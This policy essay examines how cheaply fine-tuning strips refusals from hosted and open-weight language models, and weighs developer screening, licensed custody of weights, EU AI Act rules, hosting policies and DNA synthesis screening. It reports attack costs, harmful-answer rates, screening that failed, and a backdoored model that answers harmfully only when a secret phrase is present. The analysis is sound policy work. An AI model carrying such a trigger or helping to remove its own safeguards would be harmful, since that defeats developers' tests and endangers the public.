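In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Ten examples had raised the share for the downloaded Llama 2-Chat 7B to only 50 percent. Fine-tuning without harmful intent also weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards more. After training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, it gave harmful answers to 31.8 percent of the test requests, about twice Llama 2-Chat's share.

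A stronger model was no safer. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as part of a security exercise with the company. After training on 340 examples, it gave harmful answers to 56 of 59 test requests, up from 4. Those 4 were mild requests for tax advice, an article promoting gambling and two dubious sales emails. The fine-tuned model scored 81.3 percent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 82.0 before and 69.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an attacker would have kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage.

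The removal was less complete on requests unlike the training examples. Of 16 harder requests, the altered GPT-4 refused six until the researchers prompted it further. Zhan and colleagues put the total cost at under $245, including about $180 to prepare the examples. They had to estimate the rest because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public.

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI repeated the exercise on newer services in *Illusory Safety* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning. An AI grader scored each answer on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Before the attack, the models refused almost everything, and the highest score was 6 percent. Afterwards, they all scored above 80 percent.

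The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), added more models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in several cases the newer models seemed more vulnerable. A fine-tuning job on a hosted model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general ability kept nearly all of it, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some. OpenAI and Amazon, which offered the fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training data, but this failed to stop the attacks. Google's Vertex AI service did not screen the data.

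The scores should be treated with some caution. In the earlier FAR.AI work, one altered version of a downloaded DeepSeek model scored above 93 percent even though its answers had become much worse. The researchers read samples of the other results to check that they were detailed, but did not test whether the advice worked.

These results come from tests of the services offered from 2023 to 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from April 2026, says that developers offer fine-tuning for most commercial models, so customers can still try to remove safeguards this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since the tests, and the tests can't show how well either company now screens the training data it receives.

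Removing safeguards costs roughly the same for hosted models as for downloaded ones. Attacks on hosted models have cost between $0.20 and $245, and attacks on downloaded ones between a few dollars and $200. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* calls safeguard removal far cheaper with public weights, but Stanford HAI is closer to the evidence in calling the two equally easy and affordable. Stanford HAI also argues that hosted fine-tuning gives closed models much the same risks as open ones. That seems too strong, because it leaves out what the developer can do after an attack succeeds.

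### What the developer keeps when screening fails

*MAIAM* argues that a provider can detect an attack made through its fine-tuning service and revoke the resulting model, and that nobody can do either with open weights. The claim about detection is the weaker of the two. As far as Qi and colleagues knew, their attacks set off none of OpenAI's protections. When they asked GPT-4 to judge the 100 openly harmful examples in their largest attack, it flagged all of them, so better screening was possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any other screen they tried flagged a second set of ten examples, and fine-tuning on those ten raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to 87.3 percent.

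A developer that fails to catch harmful training examples when a customer uploads them can still keep them on file, along with the customer's account and payment details. If it keeps logs, it also has every question the customer later asked the model. After learning of a new kind of attack, the developer can search these records for other customers who have used it. Meta has no comparable records for Llama 2-Chat.

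This record-keeping has a drawback for honest customers. Qi and colleagues warn that screening requires inspecting customers' data, which raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons not to let an AI company read its files, and it could fine-tune a downloaded model without sharing them.

The developer can also check the model's answers. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple output filter would have protected the closed models against the attacks they used, and complain that developers "barely seem to be even trying". Fine-tuning the model doesn't remove the filter, because it is a separate program that the developer runs. A more sophisticated attack might still get past it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a filter.

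One way a developer can limit the damage is to add its own examples of refusals to every training job. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 23.0 percent of the test requests instead of 91.8 percent, which was still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Adding refusals also reduced the accidental damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca, lowering the rate of harmful answers from 31.8 percent to about 20 percent.

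A developer can test the altered model before letting the customer use it. This should catch most accidental loss of safeguards, but a determined attacker can prepare for the test. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4.2 percent of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3 percent when the request contained a secret phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

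When the supplier keeps the weights, a repair that works reaches every customer at once. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful inputs, which made the attack harder. The researchers' original training examples still got through, but OpenAI could keep improving the filter. A developer that finds a fault in a model after releasing its weights can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

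Finally, the developer can delete the altered model and close the account. This is the biggest practical difference from the abliterated models on Hugging Face. A customer who alters a hosted model can't post it online because they never have the weights.

Deletion doesn't recover the answers the model has already given. Someone who wants a single piece of information may have it within minutes, so withdrawal is more useful against a project that needs weeks of questions. An attacker can also open a new account under another name, which is why *MAIAM* calls for identity checks that tighten as models become more capable. A customer can also escape the supplier's control through distillation, by training a second model on the hosted model's answers and keeping it.

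The developer can avoid some of these problems by not offering fine-tuning on its most capable models. Anthropic was already selling stronger models than Claude 3 Haiku when FAR.AI ran its tests. Under this restriction, honest customers have to fine-tune a weaker model or use instructions instead of training.

All of this depends on the developer keeping its weights secret. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. Security may have improved since. A successful thief would have everything that a downloader of open weights has, and the developer might not find out.

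### Weights held by licensed bodies

A government may not want its hospitals and ministries to depend on a company's servers in another country. Belfield proposes an arrangement that would partly address this concern. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would train the most advanced models together in one highly secure project. Users in the partner countries could then send requests to the project's machines. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each country, either companies or public agencies, which would fine-tune them for local purposes and sell or provide access.

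Belfield expects partners to want the second option, partly because a model responds faster and more efficiently when it runs nearby. That option would also need an inspectorate. He compares the project to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations, which inspectors monitor to check that nobody diverts the uranium or the plutonium. An international AI agency would similarly monitor licensed bodies to stop them from copying the weights or doing "some kinds of fine-tuning that would give the model dangerous capabilities".

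That wording covers fine-tuning that adds capabilities but does not clearly cover fine-tuning that removes safeguards, so a licence would have to forbid both. The comparison with low-enriched uranium also makes the model look safer than it is unless the project filters its training data, because a licensed body that wanted to misuse an unfiltered model would only have to remove its refusals.

Belfield mentions a nuclear precedent for central custody, President Eisenhower's original proposal for an international bank that would hold fissile material. Governments instead created the IAEA, which mostly inspects material that states hold. Belfield also acknowledges that his own plan is politically difficult, and ranks it as less feasible than a private or purely national project.

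Each additional holder also gives thieves another place to try. Suppose that ten licensed bodies each have a 5 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent:

- Chance that none of them loses the weights: 0.95¹⁰ = 60 percent
- Chance that at least one does: 40 percent

The 5 percent figure is invented for illustration, but the direction of the result isn't in doubt. One stolen copy is enough for everyone to have the model, whereas a fuel rod stolen from a power station can't be copied.

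### What an inspector could verify

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing fuel by counting assemblies. They know how many a station received, and all of them should be in the reactor, in the storage pool or on a ship. This doesn't work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the licensed copy still can't tell whether another exists.

Belfield would begin with easier checks. Inspectors could compare what companies publish with what they promised and with what independent testers found. They could also send coded signals to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. This check protects trade secrets because inspectors learn only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

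That method suits large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for months. Belfield takes 10²⁶ operations as the size at which a run deserves extra scrutiny. Removing the refusals from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁷, on the assumption of a million tokens of fine-tuning:

- Scrutiny threshold ÷ fine-tuning job = 10²⁶ ÷ (4.2 × 10¹⁷) = about 240 million

For a model ten times as large, the job would still be 24 million times too small to reach the threshold. Abliteration involves no training run. A licensed body would have its chips in legitimate use day and night, so an extra hour's work on one chip would not stand out.

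Belfield suggests adding site visits later, in which inspectors would check randomly chosen chips and racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. He calls full inspections a long-term goal, since the IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. Companies may also resist. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

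Inspectors could check the model itself by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. This check would detect abliteration as well as fine-tuning. But licensed bodies are supposed to fine-tune the model, so each might have dozens of legitimate versions, and someone would have to test and register every one.

| What the licensed body has to show | Possible check | What the check would miss |
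|---|---|---|
| It has run no large unreported training | Signals to random chips | Fine-tuning on a few chips, and abliteration |
| Its monitoring equipment is intact | Visits to random chips and racks | Copies on machines elsewhere |
| It is running an approved version | Fingerprint of the weights | A second, altered version |
| The approved version is safe | Test requests | Harmful answers that need a secret phrase |

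Better chips could close some of these gaps. Belfield describes secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that make a model harder to steal, and chips that start a job only when several parties have approved it. He intends the second for large training runs, but if the weights could run only on such chips, the project could in principle require approval for every fine-tuning job too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes chips that keep a verifiable log of training runs and limit the computing available for unlogged ones. The limit wouldn't stop safeguard removal, which needs little computing, but the log might record it.

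Such logging is much more realistic for a few dozen licensed data centres than for every computer that can run an open-weight model. The licensed bodies are known, they have agreed to inspection, and they can run the model only on approved equipment. But Belfield says the hardware still needs research, and until it exists an inspector would have to rely mostly on the holder to be honest about copies.

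A licensed holder would have reason to be honest, because AI chips and models go out of date quickly and a holder that lost its licence would soon be working with old ones. A supplier of enriched fuel has similar leverage over a customer that needs it. The threat of losing the licence probably deters an established company better than any inspection could, but it would do little to deter one dishonest employee with access to the weights.

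### Dependence and the risk of a cut-off

A supplier that can withdraw a dangerous model can also cut off access to a useful one for reasons unrelated to safety. Canada cut off India's nuclear supplies because of the 1974 test, but a country that builds its schools or hospitals around a foreign AI service also has to consider losing it over a trade dispute.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the fullest case that restricting access would harm poorer countries. It cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries had public cloud data centres and only 30 had any with the GPUs that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 GPU-equipped cloud regions, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Most countries therefore can't train an advanced model, but they can download a small open-weight one and adapt it to local languages and needs on ordinary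 servers. Without that option, they would have to send their data abroad.

The paper also argues that restriction pushes use out of sight, towards informal channels and providers in countries with weaker rules. It gives two main pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

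The smuggling case is more relevant, because office workers' disregard for their employer's rules is weak evidence of what a government would do if it lost access to open weights. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that evasion cancels out the benefit of the restrictions. Smuggled chips are expensive and limited in number, and prosecutors caught this network.

Falling prices might solve part of the problem. The same paper reports that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but argues that a country with cheap access to a company's model still depends on that company. That is correct, although a country with several competing suppliers is in a much better position than a country with only one.

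The paper itself offers the most practical reply. It accepts that subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more activity where auditors can see it. Some people would still evade the controls, but a university with a cheap, reliable service would have less reason to. Someone would have to fund the subsidy. Belfield reports two suggestions from France's national AI commission: a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, and a "1% AI" contribution towards computing infrastructure in developing countries. His proposed AI agency would have to spread the benefits of AI as well as inspect it, just as the IAEA has to promote civil nuclear energy.

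Belfield's shared project does much less for poorer countries. The partners he lists are rich democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The United States would probably make the decisions, though its allies could object or leave. Belfield discusses other countries in a footnote, where he makes the moral argument that people who share the risks of AI should share its benefits. He also makes a practical argument that international agreements often work as exchanges. His example is the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which poorer countries provide genetic resources and get a share of the benefits. They might similarly offer training data, or cooperation against AI misuse that could spread to rich countries. He leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them.

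Licensed holding also only partly addresses the worry about a cut-off. A country with the weights on its own soil can keep its service running during a quarrel with the supplier, but the supplier can no longer withdraw the model if the holder misuses it. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly gives permission, as a way to make smuggled chips useless. Putting these chips in licensed data centres would let the supplier withdraw the model, but it would also make the country dependent on the supplier's goodwill again.

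Competition limits what any supplier can demand. A country that dislikes the terms of a hosted or licensed model can download a Chinese open-weight one instead. That model would be somewhat less capable, but no outsider could switch it off or inspect it. Suppliers can impose strict monitoring only as long as their models are clearly better than the free ones, or their service is cheap and dependable enough that customers would choose it anyway.

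## Rules for modifiers, model hosts and DNA suppliers

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse a customer's fine-tuning job or delete the result. Once the weights are public, a government that wants to limit the damage has to regulate someone else. It could put duties on the people who alter models or on the websites that distribute the altered copies. Or it could control a material that someone would need to cause harm, such as synthetic DNA.

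### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set out when this happens.

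Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification makes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's (2025) "indicative criterion" for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

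The guidelines aren't legally binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines and judge each case individually. In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. But according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties on providers of general-purpose models still apply, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

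### How far below the threshold safeguard removal falls

Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to pretrain. Removing the refusals from its Chat version takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷, on the earlier assumption of a million tokens of fine-tuning:

- Threshold: 8.4 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.8 × 10²³ operations
- Threshold ÷ fine-tuning job: 2.8 × 10²³ ÷ (4.2 × 10¹⁷) = about 670,000

Reaching the threshold would require fine-tuning the model on about 670 billion tokens, at a cost of nearly $2 million in rented chips, while removing the refusals cost under $200. The fallback threshold is lower, at 3.3 × 10²² operations, but that is still about 80,000 times the computation needed to remove the refusals.

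The gap also grows as developers train on more text. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. A third of that is about 5 trillion, or 5 million times as many as a fine-tuning run of a million tokens would use.

Other ways of altering a model fall below the threshold too:

| Modification | Share of the original training | Distance below one third |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1 part in 2 million | About 670,000 times |
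| Longest attack on O'Brien's filtered models | 1 part in 1,800 | About 600 times |
| Abliteration | No training | Nothing to measure |

The filtered models were still resistant at the end of that attack, so restoring the missing biology would take more text, but even a hundred times as much would stay below the threshold. The rule comes closest to catching fine-tuning that adds capabilities. The seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for an attacker might pay for a third of Llama 2's pretraining, but not for a third of a leading model's training, since such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

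### What the rule was meant to catch

The Commission wanted to identify modifications so large that they amount to a new product. It borrowed the idea from EU product law, under which important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. Authorities need to know what changed in a heavily modified model, and so do companies that build on it. A modification that large has probably used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. If the original model posed systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect that risk.

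The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the computing-power criterion at present, and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It wanted most developers to be able to adapt models without taking on a provider's paperwork. The rule achieves this, since a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts will not become a provider. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much someone has added to a model, but removing safeguards adds almost nothing and still changes the model's behaviour greatly, because refusal training was shallow.

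A regulator might rely on the general test even when a modifier falls below the one-third threshold, since that criterion is only indicative. Removing a very capable model's refusals arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, however little computing it takes. This reading is possible but hard to reconcile with the rest of the Commission's position. According to its FAQ, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original computing power.

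In its guidelines, the Commission also rejects the argument that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk because its developer has added safeguards. If the Commission counts the risk as present while the safeguards are in place, removing them may not count as a significant change. This approach is sensible for judging a developer's release and fits the evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but it makes the rules harder to apply to the person who removes the safeguards.

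Even a modifier who became a provider would not, in most cases, have to restore a model's refusals. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, and are mainly to document the changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties. The important exception is a model with systemic risk, whose provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

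The Act also concerns only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. It therefore doesn't cover a person who alters a model at home and keeps it there, and it may not cover a hobbyist who uploads one. A business that sells access to an altered model is easier to bring under the Act, but the guidelines treat a company that builds a service on someone else's model as the provider of an AI system, which has separate duties. If Abliteration.ai sold a chatbot in Europe, it would have to tell users that they were talking to an AI, but the one-third rule wouldn't require it to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

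According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a model modified below the threshold, though the implication is that responsibility stays with the original provider. The law firm points out that a model fine-tuned on new data can have different biases and risks, and that nobody might document them. An original provider could hardly keep records on thousands of copies altered by strangers. But it could be expected to foresee that people will remove the refusals, and to test the model without them before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For now, that is probably the most useful requirement European law can impose.

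A rule could instead be based on behaviour, for instance on how often a model refuses before and after someone modifies it. Developers who had weakened refusals by accident would have less reason to object if the rule only required them to repair the model before publishing it. Whichever measure a government chose, it would learn of a modification only when someone published the modified model, because nobody has to ask permission first and the inputs are too cheap and common to withhold.

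### Websites that host models

A rule for hosts would apply where altered models are visible, and it would involve far fewer parties than a rule for modifiers. The European guidelines leave hosts out because they treat the person who uploads a model, rather than the website, as its provider.

Hugging Face and GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, therefore rely mostly on their own policies. Hugging Face's content policy forbids unlawful material, malware and sexual material made without the consent of the person shown. It also restricts some lawful material, such as pornography, which needs a warning label. Uploaders can "gate" a model, so users must share contact details or wait for approval before they download it. If an upload breaks the policy, Hugging Face can ask for changes, limit access to the upload or remove it.

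In practice, Hugging Face doesn't remove models just because they don't refuse requests. It lists thousands with "abliterated" in their names. It has acted against individual models for other reasons, such as GPT-4chan, which was trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Hugging Face disabled downloads of it in June 2022, but people who already had copies kept sharing them elsewhere.

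Under rules GitHub adopted in 2021, users may post software that exploits security flaws, because defenders learn from it, but they may not use the site to deliver malware in a live attack. GitHub may restrict access to code that attackers widely abuse during a campaign. It has also banned projects designed to create intimate images of people without their consent. These rules permit a tool like Heretic, because it edits a model that the user already has and doesn't attack anyone.

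The EU's Digital Omnibus goes further by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. Someone who strips those measures from an image generator and offers it as a service in Europe would probably break this rule, however little computing the change took. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a website that only stores the weights, because weights are a component of an AI system and don't generate images until someone runs them.

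This ban is easier to write than a general ban on removing safeguards because it covers a specific output with almost no legitimate use. Lawmakers don't have to define a refusal or distinguish censorship from safety. They could try the same approach with other outputs, but it is harder in biology or hacking, where researchers and defenders need some of the answers a ban would cover.

Enforcing a host's rules would take some testing, because uploaders could stop labelling altered models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, put the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000. Suppose that a host asked each of them a hundred harmful questions, and that this took an average of five minutes on one GPU at $3 an hour:

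- Time: 200,000 × 5 minutes = about 17,000 GPU-hours
- Cost: 17,000 × $3 = about $50,000

The five-minute figure is an assumption, and very large models would take more computing power, but a large company could clearly afford such a check. Interpreting the results would be harder. A plain pretrained model would fail the test even if nobody had altered it, and so would some models that lost their refusals by accident. A host could compare each model with its original if the uploader had named the original truthfully.

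Models removed by one host also tend to move to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Users organised to save the models, and 404 Media reported that July that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face.

Removing a refusal-free language model from every large site might still reduce its casual use, because many people won't look past the first page of search results. It would do less to stop determined users. The full weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, which makes them awkward to share. The LoRA add-on that removes the model's refusals is less than 100 megabytes and works with the original model, which the host has no reason to delete. A host would also have to remove tools for making these changes, such as Heretic.

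Licences give hosts and developers little extra control. Özcan and her co-authors note that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it. A supplier state can at least stop sending fuel to a customer that breaks an agreement, but a developer has nothing left to withhold from someone who already has the model's weights.

### American law on open-weight models

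The United States puts even less pressure on hosts and modifiers. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that no enforceable American framework specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models. In January 2025, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's order on reporting by advanced AI developers. An export rule issued that month would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

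The government's voluntary checks of 2026 leave the same gap, because they exempt open-source models. The Take It Down Act, a federal law that is binding on websites, gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a way for people to have intimate images of themselves removed within 48 hours. The law applies to the images but has no rules on the weights of the model that made them.

Exempting published weights from export controls is reasonable in one respect, since the controls achieve nothing for a file that anyone can download. Exempting open-weight models from checks before release is much harder to defend. A developer can't take the weights back once they are published, so an open-weight model needs these checks more than a hosted model that the developer could later withdraw.

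### How DNA screening works

Some biological harms require a material that only certain companies make. Researchers routinely order synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, which the company then manufactures and ships. A model can describe a dangerous organism in detail, but it can't supply the DNA. Screening takes place between the order and the shipment, and it works the same way whether the customer used an altered model, an ordinary one or no AI at all.

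A company that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known genetic material. Under the American framework of 2024, an order raises concern if its closest match is to a government-regulated organism or toxin, unless the same sequence also occurs in something harmless. The software also checks the protein the DNA would produce, because different sequences can encode the same protein. If there is a match, staff examine who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. A vaccine laboratory with the right permits may well have one. If the customer can't give a good explanation, the company can refuse the order and report it.

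The closest nuclear parallel to screening DNA orders is the consent right. In both cases, a supplier considers a specific request from a known customer before anything irreversible happens, and can approve it. Screening can therefore allow legitimate research that a ban would stop. Only a small share of DNA orders should need close attention, whereas almost any fine-tuning job could affect a model's refusals.

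Like controls on reprocessing plants, screening also began with an agreement among sellers. Companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and adopted a common screening protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. As with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the agreement restrains the sellers who join it.

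### What governments require in late 2026

American policy moved towards mandatory screening and then stalled. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance, issued in 2010 and revised in 2023, to a requirement attached to research funding. That requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology.

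Under the framework, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. They had not done so by early September 2026, when *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness agency ASPR, said an update would follow once a new framework was available.

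The delay matters because the framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. From that date, companies were to look not only for sequences from regulated organisms but also for others known to make an organism harmful or a substance toxic. A group of government agencies was to work out the new definition beforehand, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Because the framework is awaiting replacement, it is uncertain whether any company has to meet the stricter standard.

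Even a restored framework would cover only customers who receive federal money. A private company or individual could still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The 2025 order asked for legislative proposals within 180 days, by early November 2025. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged the White House to involve Congress sooner, because agencies need clearer legal authority to regulate sales outside federally funded research. On 3 June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials were still asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

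Supporters of a mandatory rule think it would also help American companies. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that sellers unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA, and that the law would mostly require what responsible companies already do. The first point is persuasive for foreign companies that want American customers, but less so for a seller that serves only its own region, where customers could keep buying from it.

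Britain issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the proposal doesn't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. The AI Act doesn't cover DNA orders, so a European rule on models would not make up for the delay.

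### Gaps in DNA screening

A buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, just as India needed only one replacement for Canada. Companies that screen can also miss dangerous orders, partly because each sees only its own. Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested this in 2024 by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. That is a poor result for a voluntary system, but it measures only what companies did at the time, and better software or shared records would probably have stopped some of the orders.

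AI also makes DNA orders harder to screen, because biological design tools can propose proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that such redesigned sequences often got past screening software. After developers updated the software, it still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. The study shows that suppliers can repair a screening system after it fails, but not how many of the designs would have been dangerous, because the researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

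Benchtop synthesizers could weaken the system more than any of this. They let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of sending each sequence to a supplier. Supplier states had the same problem when India built its own reprocessing plant. The 2024 framework called for manufacturers to make the machines check each sequence against an up-to-date database before producing it. That leaves the manufacturer some control, but the check has to work on a machine that sits unsupervised in the customer's building.

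Some routes to biological harm don't involve DNA synthesis. Dangerous organisms exist in nature and in laboratory collections, and some toxins come from plants. Other laws cover the possession and transfer of dangerous organisms, but a DNA supplier can only screen the orders it receives. Screening also ends when the DNA ships. A laboratory can copy DNA once it has a sample, so the supplier has to refuse an order before delivery.

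Even with these gaps, DNA screening does better on the five questions than any rule on altered models. Most customers are honest, but companies can sort suspicious orders from the rest. The material still takes specialised equipment to make, and the supplier sees each order and can refuse it. Screening does worst on the question of ways round it, as did control of reprocessing. Screening deserves more weight as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. If people can remove those safeguards from a similar open-weight model, the need to obtain material may be one of the main obstacles left.

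### Cyber misuse has no comparable step

An attacker who uses a model to write malicious code can run it immediately, without ordering anything by post. Attackers still need an internet connection, usually rented servers, and sometimes a way to receive payment. Companies that sell these can close accounts, but there are a great many of them and their services are interchangeable. Attackers can also use machines that belong to earlier victims.

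The computing power needed to run a very large altered model limits who can use it, but that limit disappears when a smaller model becomes good enough.

In a cyberattack, the closest thing to a necessary step is finding a flaw that the target hasn't fixed. Defenders can watch their own networks and repair the software, and one repair can protect every organisation that installs it, but many are slow to do so. A DNA company can stop a dangerous order by refusing one customer, while software defence depends on thousands of separate owners acting before an attacker reaches them.
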